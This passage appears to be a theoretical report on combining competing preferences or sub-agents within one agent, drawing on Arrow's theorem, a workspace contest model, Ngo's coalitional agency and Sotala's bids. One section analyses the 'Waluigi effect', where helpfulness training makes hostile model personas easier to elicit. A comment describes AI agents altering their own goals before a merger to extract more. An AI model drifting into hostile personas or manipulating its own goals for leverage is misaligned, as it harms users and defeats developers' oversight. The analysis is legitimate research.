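The animal compromised there only because its designers had given it a separate behaviour for approaching food and water together, which winner-take-all could then select. Each test demonstrates a single situation, and none compares winner-take-all with other rules. The tests also concern needs that eating or drinking reduces. Under winner-take-all, Bob's family feeling decides a later choice only if refusing the chicken weakens his veganism by then, and it isn't obvious that acting on a principle weakens it the way drinking reduces thirst.

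### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Majority voting uses only the rankings of Bob's preferences, so it avoids the need for a common scale, which is hard to justify. But it fails even in simple cases. Suppose Bob is choosing between curry, soup and pasta. On taste he ranks them in that order. On health he ranks soup first, then pasta, then curry, and on cost he ranks pasta first, then curry, then soup. Two of the three rankings put curry above soup, two put soup above pasta, and two put pasta above curry. Every dish loses to another by two votes to one, so majority voting doesn't select a best dish.

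Arrow's theorem shows that the problem extends far beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states his result with five conditions, which are as follows when applied to preferences inside one agent.

- The rule works whatever rankings the preferences happen to have.
- Its result is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
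- If every preference ranks one option strictly above another, so does the overall ranking.
- There is no preference whose strict rankings the overall ranking always follows. Arrow called such an individual a dictator.
- The overall ranking of any two options depends only on how each preference ranks those two.

When there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions, so each of the rules for Bob's dinner must either break one or be a kind of rule the theorem doesn't cover.

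Winner-take-all has a dictator, at least while the confidences stay fixed. This may be acceptable inside one person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow regarded his conditions as value judgements that express citizens' sovereignty and rationality, and Bob's preferences aren't citizens. If his conscience always outranked his other motives, we might call him strict, but he would be consistent. Bob can become inconsistent when confidence depends on context. Veganism is then the dictator in the supermarket, and family feeling may be the dictator at his parents' house, so he may rank the same two dishes differently in the two places even though his ranking in each is consistent.

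The previous section's theorem doesn't apply to a random draw, because the draw gives each option a probability instead of producing an overall ranking. The draw works for any strict rankings, it never selects an option that every preference ranks below some other, and no preference is certain to win. But we have to give up the idea that there is a fact about whether Bob, all things considered, prefers refusing the chicken to eating it.

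Ties cause another problem for random rules. If the draw in the supermarket picks Bob's family feeling, which is indifferent between brands of oat milk, it gives him no guidance. When rankings have no ties, drawing a voter at random is efficient and gives no voter a reason to lie. But *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (2016) reports that no extension of the rule to rankings with ties keeps both properties while also treating all voters alike and all options alike. (Efficiency is defined here using only rankings, so the rule can count as efficient and still miss the side dishes.) Waking preferences selectively helps, because a preference that is indifferent to the shopping would normally be latent and take no part in the draw.

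Averaging lies outside Arrow's framework because it uses more information than rankings. Nora's answers about gambles on the weather gave us utilities for one person, without any comparison between people. But Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, cite Kalai and Schmeidler's 1977 proof that Arrow's impossibility still holds when individuals have such utilities, provided there are at least four options. To avoid the impossibility, a rule has to compare one preference's gain with another's loss, and Arrow thought that adding different people's utilities made no sense.

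The table for Bob's dinner puts his preferences on a common scale by scoring each preference's worst option 0 and its best option 10. This natural way of comparing preferences breaks the fifth condition. Suppose Bob could also storm out of the house. This option scores 10 on his veganism, the same as refusing, but −30 on the old scale for his family feeling, far below any other option. If we rescale his family feeling so that storming out is 0 and chicken is still 10, refusing rises to 7.5 and the side dishes to 8.75. The weighted averages are now 9.0 for refusing, 8.3 for the side dishes, 6.0 for storming out and 4.0 for the chicken. Adding an option that Bob was never going to choose has switched his choice from the side dishes to refusing.

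Brandl and Brandt keep most of Arrow's conditions by letting the result be a mixture of options, such as a lottery or a division of time or money, and by no longer requiring preferences over mixtures to be transitive. They also assume that a voter prefers whichever of two mixtures is more likely to yield the option the voter likes better. Under these assumptions, exactly one rule meets Arrow's other conditions and treats all voters alike. If one option is drawn at random from each of two mixtures, the rule chooses the mixture whose option a random voter is more likely to prefer. For the curry, soup and pasta, the best mixture is a third of each, which Bob could reach by rotating the dishes through the week.

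This rule gives the weaker preference less influence than we might expect from a random rule. If we treat confidences of 0.6 and 0.4 as 60 voters and 40 voters, refusing the meal beats each of the other options by 20 votes. Bob then refuses with certainty, as he does under winner-take-all. The rule chooses at random only when no option beats all the others, so a preference with 40 per cent of the weight needn't win 40 per cent of the time.

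### A contest for attention

So far, the situation and Bob's character have determined which preferences are active. In the 2026 proposal, preferences also compete for salience. *Game-Theoretic Foundations of Competition for Conscious Access* (Drousiotis, Spirakis and Nikoletseas, 2026) models a similar competition mathematically. It starts from theories in which many unconscious processes run in parallel and compete for a small "workspace". Whatever enters the workspace becomes available to the rest of the mind for reasoning, speech and control of behaviour.

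The paper's example is a student trying to solve a mathematical problem while worrying about an emotionally charged encounter. The mathematics may be more useful to think about, but the worry may be easier to amplify. The paper treats each as the product of a module, a part of the mind that puts effort into getting its content noticed. Game theory describes how the modules' efforts respond to one another, but the modules don't deliberate.

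Module i has content of value vᵢ, which measures how useful it would be to become conscious of it. The module adds an effort eᵢ, and the sum is its score:

sᵢ = vᵢ + eᵢ

There is one place in the workspace. The probability that module i gets it follows the logit rule:

σᵢ = exp(βsᵢ) / (exp(βs₁) + exp(βs₂) + …)

where the sum covers all the modules. The number β is the intensity of the competition. When β is close to 0, every module has nearly the same chance. When β is very large, the module with the highest score almost always wins. Each module's payoff is

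uᵢ = σᵢBᵢ − cᵢ(eᵢ)

where Bᵢ is its benefit from getting in and cᵢ is the cost of its effort, which rises more and more steeply. An equilibrium is a set of efforts at which no module could increase its payoff by changing only its own.

Suppose the mathematics has a value of 2 and the worry has a value of 1.8. Each module's benefit equals its value, and its cost is (γᵢ/2)eᵢ². We set γ₁ = 4 for the mathematics and γ₂ = 1 for the worry, so amplifying the worry has a quarter of the cost of amplifying the mathematics by the same amount.

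A little more effort raises a module's chance of access at the rate βσ(1 − σ). With two modules, σ(1 − σ) is the same for both, so call it q. At an equilibrium, the benefit of a little more effort equals the penalty for it, so βvᵢq = γᵢeᵢ. Effort is therefore 2βq/4 = 0.5βq for the mathematics and 1.8βq for the worry, a lead of 1.3βq for the worry. Since q is largest when access is evenly split, at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, this lead can be at most 1.3β/4. The worry gets more than half the access only if its lead in effort exceeds the mathematics' lead of 0.2 in value. This requires 1.3β/4 > 0.2, or β above roughly 0.62.

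Drousiotis and colleagues call this outcome *capture*: the less valuable content gets the larger share of access because it is easier to amplify. For costs of this form the threshold is

β* = 4(v₁ − v₂) / (v₂/γ₂ − v₁/γ₁)

If v₂/γ₂ is no greater than v₁/γ₁, capture can't occur at any intensity. The general theorem covers other cost functions whose slope always rises at or above some minimum positive rate. Let A(q) be the less valuable module's effort minus the other module's effort at a given q. If A never falls as q rises, an equilibrium with capture exists exactly when A(1/4) > v₁ − v₂, and there is only one such equilibrium.

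At β = 0.5, just below the threshold, the mathematics scores about 2.06 and the worry about 2.03, so the mathematics gets about 50.5 per cent of the access. At β = 2 the scores are about 2.22 and 2.59, and the worry gets about 68 per cent. If neither module could make any effort, raising β would favour the better content, and the mathematics would get 52.5 per cent at β = 0.5 and 60 per cent at β = 2. Amplification reverses this because small differences in score matter more when β is high, which gives each module more reason to make an effort to raise its score.

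At β = 2, the struggle also lowers the sum of the two payoffs, from about 1.92 without any effort to about 1.46 at the equilibrium. Most of the loss, about 0.41, comes from the effort. Only about 0.05 comes from the student having the worse content in mind more often, since the worry is worth almost as much as the mathematics. The paper leaves general results on such losses to later work.

Content worth half as much as its competitor can also capture attention, but it needs a large cost advantage. If the worry were worth 1 instead of 1.8, with the same costs, the threshold for β would be 8. The theorem is not guaranteed to apply at that value, because it assumes that a module's extra effort always brings diminishing returns, and with these numbers the paper's condition guarantees this only up to a β of about 3.2. If the cost of amplifying the worry were a quarter of what it is here, the threshold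 would drop to about 1.14, well within the range where the theorem applies.

The modules don't have to calculate any of this. Drousiotis and colleagues prove that if each module adjusts its effort in small steps in the direction that raises its own payoff, the efforts settle at the only equilibrium, as long as costs rise steeply enough compared with the intensity and the benefits. In the student's case, this condition holds for β up to about 1.2.

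### Why the highest score can't always win

The logit rule sometimes gives access to the module with the lower score, but Drousiotis and colleagues prove that a rule that always gave access to the module with the single highest score would not be robust. They call a rule robust if it is continuous, meaning that small changes in the scores make only small changes in the probabilities of access.

To see why, suppose the worry's score stays at 0 while the mathematics' score, x, rises slowly from just below 0 to just above it, and any other modules score far below both. While x is negative, the worry has the highest score, so the mathematics has probability 0 of gaining access. As soon as x is positive, that probability must be 1. It jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0 however slowly x rises, so the rule isn't continuous. The paper gives this as a reason to use smooth rules such as the logit rule.

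The result is correct, but it supports smooth rules less strongly than it appears to. A logit rule with β = 100 is continuous, but in practice it is almost as abrupt as winner-take-all, because a lead of 0.1 in score raises a module's chance from 50 per cent to more than 99.99 per cent. An agent can also avoid flitting between two nearly equal options without relying on chance. The simulated animal of Gershenson García and colleagues tends to finish what it has started, and it stops drinking early only when something dangerous comes near. The proof doesn't cover such a rule, because it assumes that access depends only on the current scores and not on which module won last.

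### From mental contents to preferences

Drousiotis and colleagues model representations such as a mathematical problem or a worry. This report extends their contest to preferences, which they don't do. Their paper is purely theoretical and contains no measurements of anyone's values, costs or competition intensity, so the figures for the student show how the model behaves and aren't evidence about actual students.

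In the extension to Bob, his two preferences are the modules, getting access means becoming active, and vᵢ measures how good it would be for Bob to have that preference in mind. Each of the student's modules benefited from access exactly as much as its content was worth to the student, but a preference that wants power over its rivals may have more at stake than Bob does. The general theorem allows for this. Suppose the values are still 2 and 1.8 and both preferences are equally hard to amplify, with γ = 4. If the first has a benefit of 2 and the second a benefit of 4, the same derivation gives a threshold intensity of 4 × 0.2 / (4/4 − 2/4) = 1.6. Above that threshold, the preference that is worse for Bob gets more of his attention because it has more to gain, even though it is no easier to amplify.

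Guilt is harder to include because the contest happens only once, so its result can't affect later choices. To reproduce Bob's week after Christmas, we would have to let a defeat change the next contest, perhaps by making the losing preference easier to amplify. If the change were large enough, Bob's two preferences would take turns winning. Drousiotis and colleagues note that they have yet to study repeated contests.

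The contest also determines only what Bob has in mind, not what he does. If he acts on whichever preference wins the single place in the workspace, the contest becomes a version of the random draw in which the contest sets the odds and confidence plays no separate role. Bob then either refuses the meal or eats the chicken, and never settles for the side dishes. To weigh the two preferences against each other, he would have to hold both in mind at once, which requires a workspace with at least two places.

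## Sub-agents as a coalition with agreed rules

When preferences compete for attention, one can win because it is easy to amplify, whether or not it is good for Bob. Richard Ngo's theory of coalitional agency, sketched in March 2025, also assumes that the parts of an agent compete. But he expects them to look for rules that limit the competition, and he thinks those rules largely determine what the whole agent is like.

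### Why goals would learn to fight

Ngo admires active inference but thinks it leaves out strategy between an agent's own goals, because it treats the agent as cooperative on the inside and strategic only towards other agents. The biggest obstacle to one goal is often another goal of the same agent, so a goal that can learn from experience will learn to avoid or win such conflicts. For example, Nora's wish to get fit may lose to television every evening until she starts putting on her running shoes before she leaves work. Ngo would see this as a strategy the wish has learned.

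He wants a "scale-free" theory, one that applies equally to the parts of a person, a person, a company and a country. His sub-agents are clusters of beliefs and goals that are roughly consistent with one another. The clusters are small if we demand strict consistency, such as someone's beliefs and desires about one object, but can be as large as an ideology if we demand less. Sub-agents at the bottom of the hierarchy have very narrow tasks. One whose task is to pick up a cup might get a utility of 1 for succeeding within a second, 0 for failing and −10 for knocking the cup over.

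A commenter doubted that one theory could fit every level. Evolution favours cooperation among an animal's parts because they live or die together, but the members of a community have partly separate fates. Ngo's argument, however, is about learning rather than evolution, and it depends on what the learning rewards. If Nora's wish to get fit is rewarded whenever she runs, it will get better at overriding her other wishes, even at her expense. It gains nothing by overriding them if it is rewarded for how well her life goes overall. Ngo thinks goals in human minds do learn to fight each other, but he offers no evidence about what they are rewarded for.

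### Why stated confidence is a poor basis for power

Suppose one of Nora's sub-agents, her ambition, prefers that she spend 8 hours of Saturday on a work project, and another, her wish for rest, prefers 2. Active inference would average the two preferences, weighting each by its precision. With equal weights, she works (2 + 8) / 2 = 5 hours. If her ambition triples its stated confidence, she works (1 × 2 + 3 × 8) / 4 = 6.5 hours. Her ambition has moved the result towards its preference without any change in the project.

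Fixing the weights doesn't solve the problem, because her ambition can exaggerate the number of hours instead. If it asks for 14, the average is 8. Her wish for rest can respond by lowering its request, but only to 0. Her ambition then asks for 16 and still gets its 8 hours. It wins because it has more room to exaggerate upwards than her wish for rest has to exaggerate downwards.

Ngo concludes that sub-agents unable to guarantee one another's honesty will want an *incentive-compatible* decision rule, under which none of them gains by misreporting what it wants or expects. The best-known of his examples is sharing a cake by having one party cut and the other choose. The cutter can secure half the cake by cutting it into two pieces it values equally. The method isn't fully incentive-compatible, since a cutter who knows that the chooser loves icing can offer a small piece with icing and keep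 a large one without. Ngo also lists simpler rules, such as giving each sub-agent sole charge of one type of decision, or letting one sub-agent choose which other to delegate to.

Another commenter objected that incentive compatibility is too easy to achieve. By a standard result called the revelation principle, a rule that leads sub-agents to exaggerate can be replaced by one that builds in the exaggeration and gives the same result when they answer honestly. For Nora's Saturday, the new rule would ask both sub-agents how many hours they want her to work and take the middle value of their two answers and 12, which is half a day. The middle of 2, 8 and 12 is 8. Neither sub-agent can do better by lying, but Nora still works the 8 hours she worked when both exaggerated. If the rule took the lower of the two answers instead, neither would gain by lying either, and she would work only 2.

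Honesty therefore doesn't determine which honest rule the sub-agents should adopt, and Ngo suggests that they bargain over it. They could in principle use the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the agreement with the highest product of the parties' gains over having no agreement. Bargaining theory is usually about agreeing on a particular outcome, but sub-agents can't foresee every decision they will face, so Ngo wants them to agree on a way of making decisions. He knew of little work on how to do this.

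### Markets for beliefs

Ngo proposes a different mechanism for each of three tasks, which are predicting what will happen, choosing an action and deciding what to value.

For predictions, he favours a market. Suppose a share pays 1 if Saturday is dry and nothing if it rains, and trades at 0.4. A sub-agent that puts the chance of dry weather at 0.7 expects to gain 0.3 on each share, so it buys, which raises the price. If it kept buying until the price reached 0.9, it would expect to lose money on every share that cost more than 0.7. Sub-agents therefore expect to lose money by exaggerating, which they didn't when they could simply state their confidence. The market also lets sub-agents specialise in what they know and rewards them for spotting contradictions. If shares in "dry" and "not dry" together cost less than 1, anyone who buys both makes a certain profit.

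But these incentives work only if a sub-agent cares more about its winnings than about what Nora does with the forecast. The sub-agent that loves the outdoors might knowingly overpay for "dry" shares if the higher price made her go hiking. It might accept the loss for one Saturday on the ridge, but each wrong bet would shrink its budget and make the strategy harder to repeat.

### Auctions for actions

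Ngo doesn't think a market can choose actions. A trader can profit by predicting any one part of a complex plan, but a sub-agent that wants the plan carried out needs every part to happen. One plan therefore has to control the whole agent for a while. If the agent picks the plan with the highest stated value, each sub-agent has a reason to overstate the value of its own plan.

His solution is an auction from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), which is about agents that can't work out everything that follows from what they know. Suppose one option pays the value of a binary digit far into π, either 0 or 1, and another pays 0.6 for certain. Under standard theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which may be impossible in practice. A sensible agent should learn that such digits are worth about 0.5 on average and take the 0.6.

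The agent in the paper consults a set of hypotheses about how to act. Each hypothesis has a wealth, which records how well it has kept its promises. In every round, the agent takes the following steps.

1. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1.
2. Each bids the amount it has promised, or all its wealth if that is less.
3. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends.
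4. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward that the agent actually gets.
5. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

Suppose two hypotheses compete for Nora's evenings. The television hypothesis promises 0.9, but television is worth only 0.3 to her. The running hypothesis promises 0.6 and delivers it. Both start with a wealth of 1, and we ignore the allowances at first. On the first evening, the television hypothesis wins with a bid of 0.9, earns 0.3 and is left with 0.4. On the second evening it can bid only 0.4, so the running hypothesis wins, pays 0.6 and gets 0.6 back. The running hypothesis can keep winning because its promises are accurate.

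The allowances give television further chances. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest one scheme in which hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. If television is hypothesis number 1, it receives 1/100 on the hundredth evening and less on each later one. Suppose its wealth passes 0.6 on that evening, so that it outbids running. It pays 0.6 and earns 0.3, so it has to save another 0.3 from its allowances before it can win again, which it does on about evening 135 and then about evening 182. The agent tests television less and less often but never stops, so it can find out if television improves.

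The paper proves that an agent built this way doesn't overestimate its rewards in the long run. If an available option reliably gives a reward of at least some amount, and the agent can identify that option efficiently, its average reward eventually reaches at least that amount. These guarantees hold only in the limit and cover only the reward from the present decision, not that decision's effect on later ones.

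The auction doesn't fully account for sub-agents that bid strategically. Ngo says that rational sub-agents will never bid more than they expect to receive, but a commenter replied that one might overbid to mislead its rivals and profit later. A sub-agent could also gain by underbidding. On the second evening, running could have bid 0.41 instead of 0.6 and kept the difference of 0.19. The hypotheses in the paper don't do this because they are fixed procedures that don't try to gain wealth. Oesterheld and colleagues note that they chose this type of auction for simplicity and that a second-price auction would also work. In a second-price auction the winner pays the runner-up's bid, so in a single round no bid does better than an honest one.

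The auction also assumes that all the sub-agents accept the same measure of reward. Nora's television and running sub-agents make different predictions about what will satisfy her, and her evening shows which was right. Bob's vegan and family sub-agents have different standards for a good dinner, so how the dinner turns out can't show that either is mistaken.

### Votes for values

Ngo therefore proposes random ballot voting for disagreements about values. This is the random draw from the previous section, which avoids Arrow's theorem. Each sub-agent's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Ngo adds bargaining before the vote, an idea he takes from Toby Newberry and Toby Ord, who model moral decisions as a parliament whose members represent different moral views.

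Bargaining can fix the main problem with random draws. At Bob's Christmas dinner, the side dishes satisfied both preferences better than a draw did, so both sub-agents have a reason to switch their votes to them. Ngo expects pairs of sub-agents to make such deals repeatedly and form coalitions of coalitions.

However, bargaining also rewards threats, as Ngo acknowledges. Bob's veganism rates refusing the meal and storming out of the house at 10 each, but his family feeling rates storming out at −30. If the veganism threatens to cast its 60 per cent of the votes for storming out, the family feeling faces an average of 0.6 × (−30) + 0.4 × 10 = −14. It would then rather accept a refusal, which it rates at 0. If the threat works, the veganism gets 10 instead of the 8 it would get from the side dishes, and it loses nothing by the threat if the deal fails. Sub-agents that expect this have a reason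 to adopt extreme positions from the start.

### The argument about cake

Ngo rejects economists' simpler method for combining agents. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group and all its members maximise expected utility, and the group never goes against its members' unanimous preferences, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

Ngo imagines two sub-agents, A and B, that each care only about how much cake they get and value each extra cake as much as the last. Say there are 10 cakes, and A gets x of them. If A has weight w, the combined agent maximises wx + (1 − w)(10 − x). At w = 0.51 it gives A all the cakes, and at w = 0.49 it gives B all of them. At exactly 0.5 every division scores 5, so the smallest outside inducement could lead it to give all the cakes to either one. A and B could toss a coin for the cakes, but an expected utility maximiser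 can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results, and the loser would have a strong reason to break the deal.

Ngo thinks this reveals a deeper fault in using a weighted sum, which gives A and B no way to build in fairness between them. He notes that Scott Garrabrant, another theorist of agency, rejects the independence condition for a similar reason. Garrabrant argues that a rational agent should be able to commit to fairness through an earlier agreement, even if this makes it prefer a coin toss to either result.

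One commenter replied that sub-agents like A and B would gladly accept a gamble. Suppose their shared budget buys 12 cakes for whichever of them is cheaper to supply or 10 for the other, and each has an even chance of being the cheaper one. If they split the budget equally, each gets either 6 cakes or 5, an average of 5.5. If the whole budget goes to the cheaper one, each gets either 12 cakes or none, an average of 6. If each extra cake is worth less to them than the last, maximizing the weighted sum of their utilities can divide the cakes anyway. With a utility of √x for x cakes and equal weights, it gives about 6.5 cakes to the cheaper one and 4.5 to the other.

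Ngo accepted these points but said that the deal fails once the bargaining is less than ideal. Each sub-agent has a reason to lie about the cost of its cake, and a sub-agent that learns it will get nothing has a reason to defect. Outsiders can also exploit the arrangement. If a friend of A's offers cheap pies on the condition that A eats them, it isn't clear whether B's resources should go towards them.

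A second commenter argued that two merging agents should want an efficient result, meaning one where neither can gain without the other losing. Every such result maximises some weighted sum of the agents' utilities, although they may need an initial coin toss to choose between equally good options. An efficient merger therefore produces a single agent that maximises one such sum. Ngo answered with the example of a marriage. A couple who divide up their responsibilities will sometimes work against each other, which is inefficient. They could avoid this by putting one spouse in charge, provided that spouse agreed to look after the other's interests. But few people would trust anyone with that much power, so both spouses keep some of it and accept the inefficiency.

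A third commenter suggested that two AI systems could solve the trust problem by jointly building a replacement while watching each other. Ngo replied that this works only if the goals are written explicitly in the code, and that it rewards an agent for changing its own goals before the merger. For example, an agent that first makes itself furious about the lack of cake can truthfully demand more.

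The commenters are right that a weighted sum is more flexible than the cake example suggests. Ngo's case depends on whether sub-agents can trust one another, which is unclear when they are all in one person's mind. Bob's sub-agents can't use contracts to hold each other to an agreement. But Ngo says that sub-agents have access to many of the same facts and experiences, which should make it harder for one to lie about what it wants.

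### Agents as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat one part of the theory mathematically: when every sub-agent can gain from joining a larger agent. Following active inference, they represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes that describes both what it predicts and what it favours. An agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. This matches the training of language models, which rewards a model for giving a high log-probability to the text it sees.

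The paper compares two ways to combine such agents. Linear pooling takes the weighted average of their probabilities:

P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + β₂P₂(o) + …

where o is an outcome and the weights β add up to 1. Logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms instead, which amounts to multiplying powers of the probabilities:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … / Z

where Z makes the results add up to 1. If an agent considers an outcome almost impossible, a logarithmic pool makes it unlikely even if others favour it, so each agent has something close to a veto.

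A sub-agent gains from joining the coalition if its average utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own. Lee and colleagues prove that, with only two outcomes, a logarithmic pool can't make one sub-agent better off without making another worse off. Suppose one sub-agent gives "stay at home" a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.9. With equal weights, the pool gives it about 0.79. Both favour staying at home, so the increase from 0.6 benefits the first and the decrease from 0.9 harms the second. If two sub-agents favour opposite outcomes, the pooled probability lies between theirs and both lose.

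With three or more outcomes, all the agents can gain. In an example that uses the paper's construction for two agents, both mostly favour staying at home, but one has a minor interest in concerts and the other in the gym.

| Outcome | Concert sub-agent | Gym sub-agent | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.978 | 0.899 |
| Concert | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.0505 |
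| Gym | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.0505 |

To get the logarithmic pool, we take the square root of the product in each row. This gives 0.899 for home and √(0.1 × 0.001) = 0.01 for each of the others. Dividing by their sum, 0.919, gives the figures in the table. The concert sub-agent's average utility under its own distribution is

0.899 ln 0.899 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.001 ln 0.001 ≈ −0.333

The concert sub-agent's figure rises to about −0.204 under the logarithmic pool and falls to about −0.561 under the linear pool. The gym sub-agent's figures are the same. Both gain under logarithmic pooling because it makes staying at home, the outcome they both like best, more likely. The concert sub-agent gains even though the probability of the gym, its least favourite outcome, rises from 0.001 to 0.011.

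Under linear pooling, no agent can gain without another losing, however many outcomes there are. Averaging different distributions gives a result more spread out than its members are on average, and the proof shows that the members' weighted average gain is then always negative. The paper describes linear pooling as a random dictatorship, in which one member's distribution is picked at random, and calls such arrangements inherently unstable. This raises a difficulty for Ngo's earlier proposal, because random ballot voting without bargaining is also a random dictatorship. The stability would have to come from the deals agents make before the vote.

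The gains from logarithmic pooling are also less impressive than they seem, because the definition compares the coalition with what a sub-agent predicts when alone, not with the best it could do alone. The concert sub-agent would do better than in the coalition if Nora always stayed at home, with a utility of ln 0.899, or about −0.106. It could get that result without a partner by always acting on its own favourite outcome.

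Logarithmic pooling also gives sub-agents a reason to exaggerate. If the sub-agent that gives home 0.9 in the two-outcome example claimed 0.99, the pool would give home about 0.92 instead of 0.79, and that sub-agent would gain from joining instead of losing by it. The theorems assume that the pool uses each member's true distribution, so they don't show that a coalition could get its members to reveal theirs.

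Some of the paper's other results give less reason to hope for a scale-free theory. An agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own sub-agents loses. For example, Nora may benefit from joining a demanding team even though her wish for sleep loses out. For some collections of agents, no choice of weights lets every member gain. We can also split any distribution that gives every outcome some probability into any number of different sub-agents that give the same distribution when pooled, so being able to describe Nora as a coalition is no evidence that she is one.

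### Benevolent and hostile personas

Lee and colleagues apply their framework to the "Waluigi effect" in language models, named after the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games. Users have reported that after developers train a model to be helpful, it can become easier to draw out the opposite behaviour, such as hostility. In the framework, the model is a logarithmic pool of personas. "Luigi" is a benevolent persona, and "Waluigi" pushes the probabilities in roughly the opposite direction.

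Suppose each unit of Luigi's weight changes the model's overall behaviour by +1, each unit of Waluigi's by −1 and each unit of a neutral persona's by 0. If Luigi's weight rises by 0.10 and the overall behaviour may change by at most 0.03, Waluigi's weight has to rise by at least 0.07. Since the weights always add up to 1, the neutral persona's weight then falls by at least 0.17.

The result depends on where the extra weight comes from. If another benevolent persona with a push of +1 loses 0.10 of weight, the behaviour doesn't change and Waluigi gains nothing. The paper's simplest version of the theorem excludes this case by assuming that no persona on Luigi's side loses weight. But it counts neutral personas as on Luigi's side, so no persona is left to supply the extra weight for both Luigi and Waluigi. The paper's more general inequality does cover the example above.

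Waluigi gains weight only because the model's overall behaviour stays nearly fixed, so the model as a whole hardly becomes more hostile. But developers who train a model to be helpful usually want its behaviour to change. To explain the reported effect, the theory would also have to show that users can more easily draw out a persona with more weight.

Another theorem states that when developers can change the model only by a limited amount, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces the probability of a harmful outcome more than strengthening Luigi alone. The proof uses an approximation for small changes, and the paper reports no experiment on a language model. Lee and colleagues present the analysis as a theoretical baseline. They describe the personas as heuristic names for parts of the mathematical model, and these parts need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained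 network.

### The hypothesis that the rules converge

Ngo's most ambitious claim, which he calls the coalitional agency hypothesis, is that two routes often lead to something like his combination of markets, auctions and votes. One route starts with separate utility maximisers and lets them bargain over a decision rule, and the other starts with an active inference agent and protects it against scheming among its parts. The market's prices would then give the whole agent its beliefs, and the result of the vote would give it its goals.

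Ngo supports this with Andrew Critch's work on agents that share control of a machine but disagree about the future. Critch found that they should in effect bet their influence on their predictions. Suppose two sub-agents start with equal influence, and the first gives rain a probability of 0.8 while the second gives it 0.4. If it rains, their influence should be in the ratio 0.8 to 0.4, which gives the first two-thirds. If it stays dry, the ratio should be 0.2 to 0.6, which gives the second three-quarters. This looks like a prediction market that emerges from bargaining, and Ngo reads it as evidence that such markets are the default result.

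It supports only the part of the hypothesis about beliefs. No one has shown that bargaining sub-agents would also settle on auctions for actions and random ballots for values, and Ngo called his account vague and tentative. The sub-agents might instead agree to let one of them rule, which a later section discusses. A commenter added that conflict between many imperfectly rational parts is messy and depends on details, so it may be hard for anyone building agents this way to show that the goals of the whole would stay stable. Ngo intends his rules to contain such conflict, but he has not proved that they would.

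## Competing preferences without sub-agents

Ngo's sub-agents bargain, and the rivals in the 2026 proposal try to take power from one another. Both theories need parts that can respond to what other parts do, and preferably anticipate it. Several writers think preferences compete in a simpler way, without anticipating anything, as two trees compete for light.

### Bids for control

Kaj Sotala's series of LessWrong posts describes the mind as a collection of subsystems with different priorities. He calls them subagents, a term he uses loosely enough to include the habit of checking a phone when bored. His account of how they compete draws on research into the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions. Brain systems may call for different movements, but only one can control the muscles at a time. Each sends the basal ganglia a signal for or against an action, which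 Sotala calls a bid, and a successful bid inhibits the other systems.

His example is a diner in Jurassic Park. While the diner eats, the hunger system's bid suppresses the threat system, so he doesn't jump up from the table for no reason. When two velociraptors charge in through the window, the threat system's bid grows until the basal ganglia stop inhibiting that system and inhibit the hunger system instead. This widens the gap between the two bids further, and the diner runs.

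Bids are also weighted by the importance of the concern behind them. Sotala thinks the result is roughly an expected utility calculation, in which a bid's strength reflects how likely its action is to be best. Suppose a diner's hunger system gives eating a 0.9 probability of being best, with a weight of 1. He hears a noise outside, and his threat system gives fleeing a probability of 0.2, with a weight of 10. The weighted bids are 0.9 for eating and 2 for fleeing, so he flees even though he is probably safe.

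Sotala uses the same mechanism to explain *akrasia*, or acting against one's better judgement. He would like to let his mind wander when he is bored, but he looks at social media instead. The phone has rewarded him directly many times, while the benefits of a wandering mind are more remote. Sometimes the phone is the better choice, because he finds an interesting article. The habit therefore keeps winning until he learns to notice the urge early enough for other subsystems to bid against it. A preference can thus persist for years against a person's wishes without any strategic planning.

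Sotala concludes that the mind as a whole judges the old behaviour to be better. This adds little, because we could say the same whatever he did.

Bids can even produce behaviour that looks planned. Sotala imagines Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing was unsafe and so says yes to every request. As an adult he takes on too much and begins to avoid anyone who might ask him for something. When that isn't enough, he becomes exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for letting people down. The three responses fit together, but the second and third appeared only after the one before had caused trouble, and nothing in Eric had to foresee the whole pattern.

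In other parts of Sotala's series, the subagents are closer to real agents, and some work to keep painful memories out of consciousness. One reader suggested that these subagents are only what we see when a single background process acts on hidden goals and beliefs. Sotala found this very plausible but didn't know how to test it against the alternative.

If Bob's preferences compete through bids, the winning preference at Christmas dinner inhibits the losing one. Bob might then eat the chicken happily and feel guilty only on the drive home, when his feeling for his family no longer inhibits his veganism. The end of that inhibition would be enough to bring back the guilt, without any action by his veganism.

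### Bids as evidence

The neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet gives a similar account of the lamprey, a simple fish, in which regions of its brain bid for control using dopamine, a chemical messenger, as their currency. Scott Alexander discusses this account but prefers to treat each bid as a level of evidence. A high bid from the region that controls fleeing is then very strong evidence that fleeing is the best thing to do, and the basal ganglia weigh it against the other evidence using Bayes' theorem.

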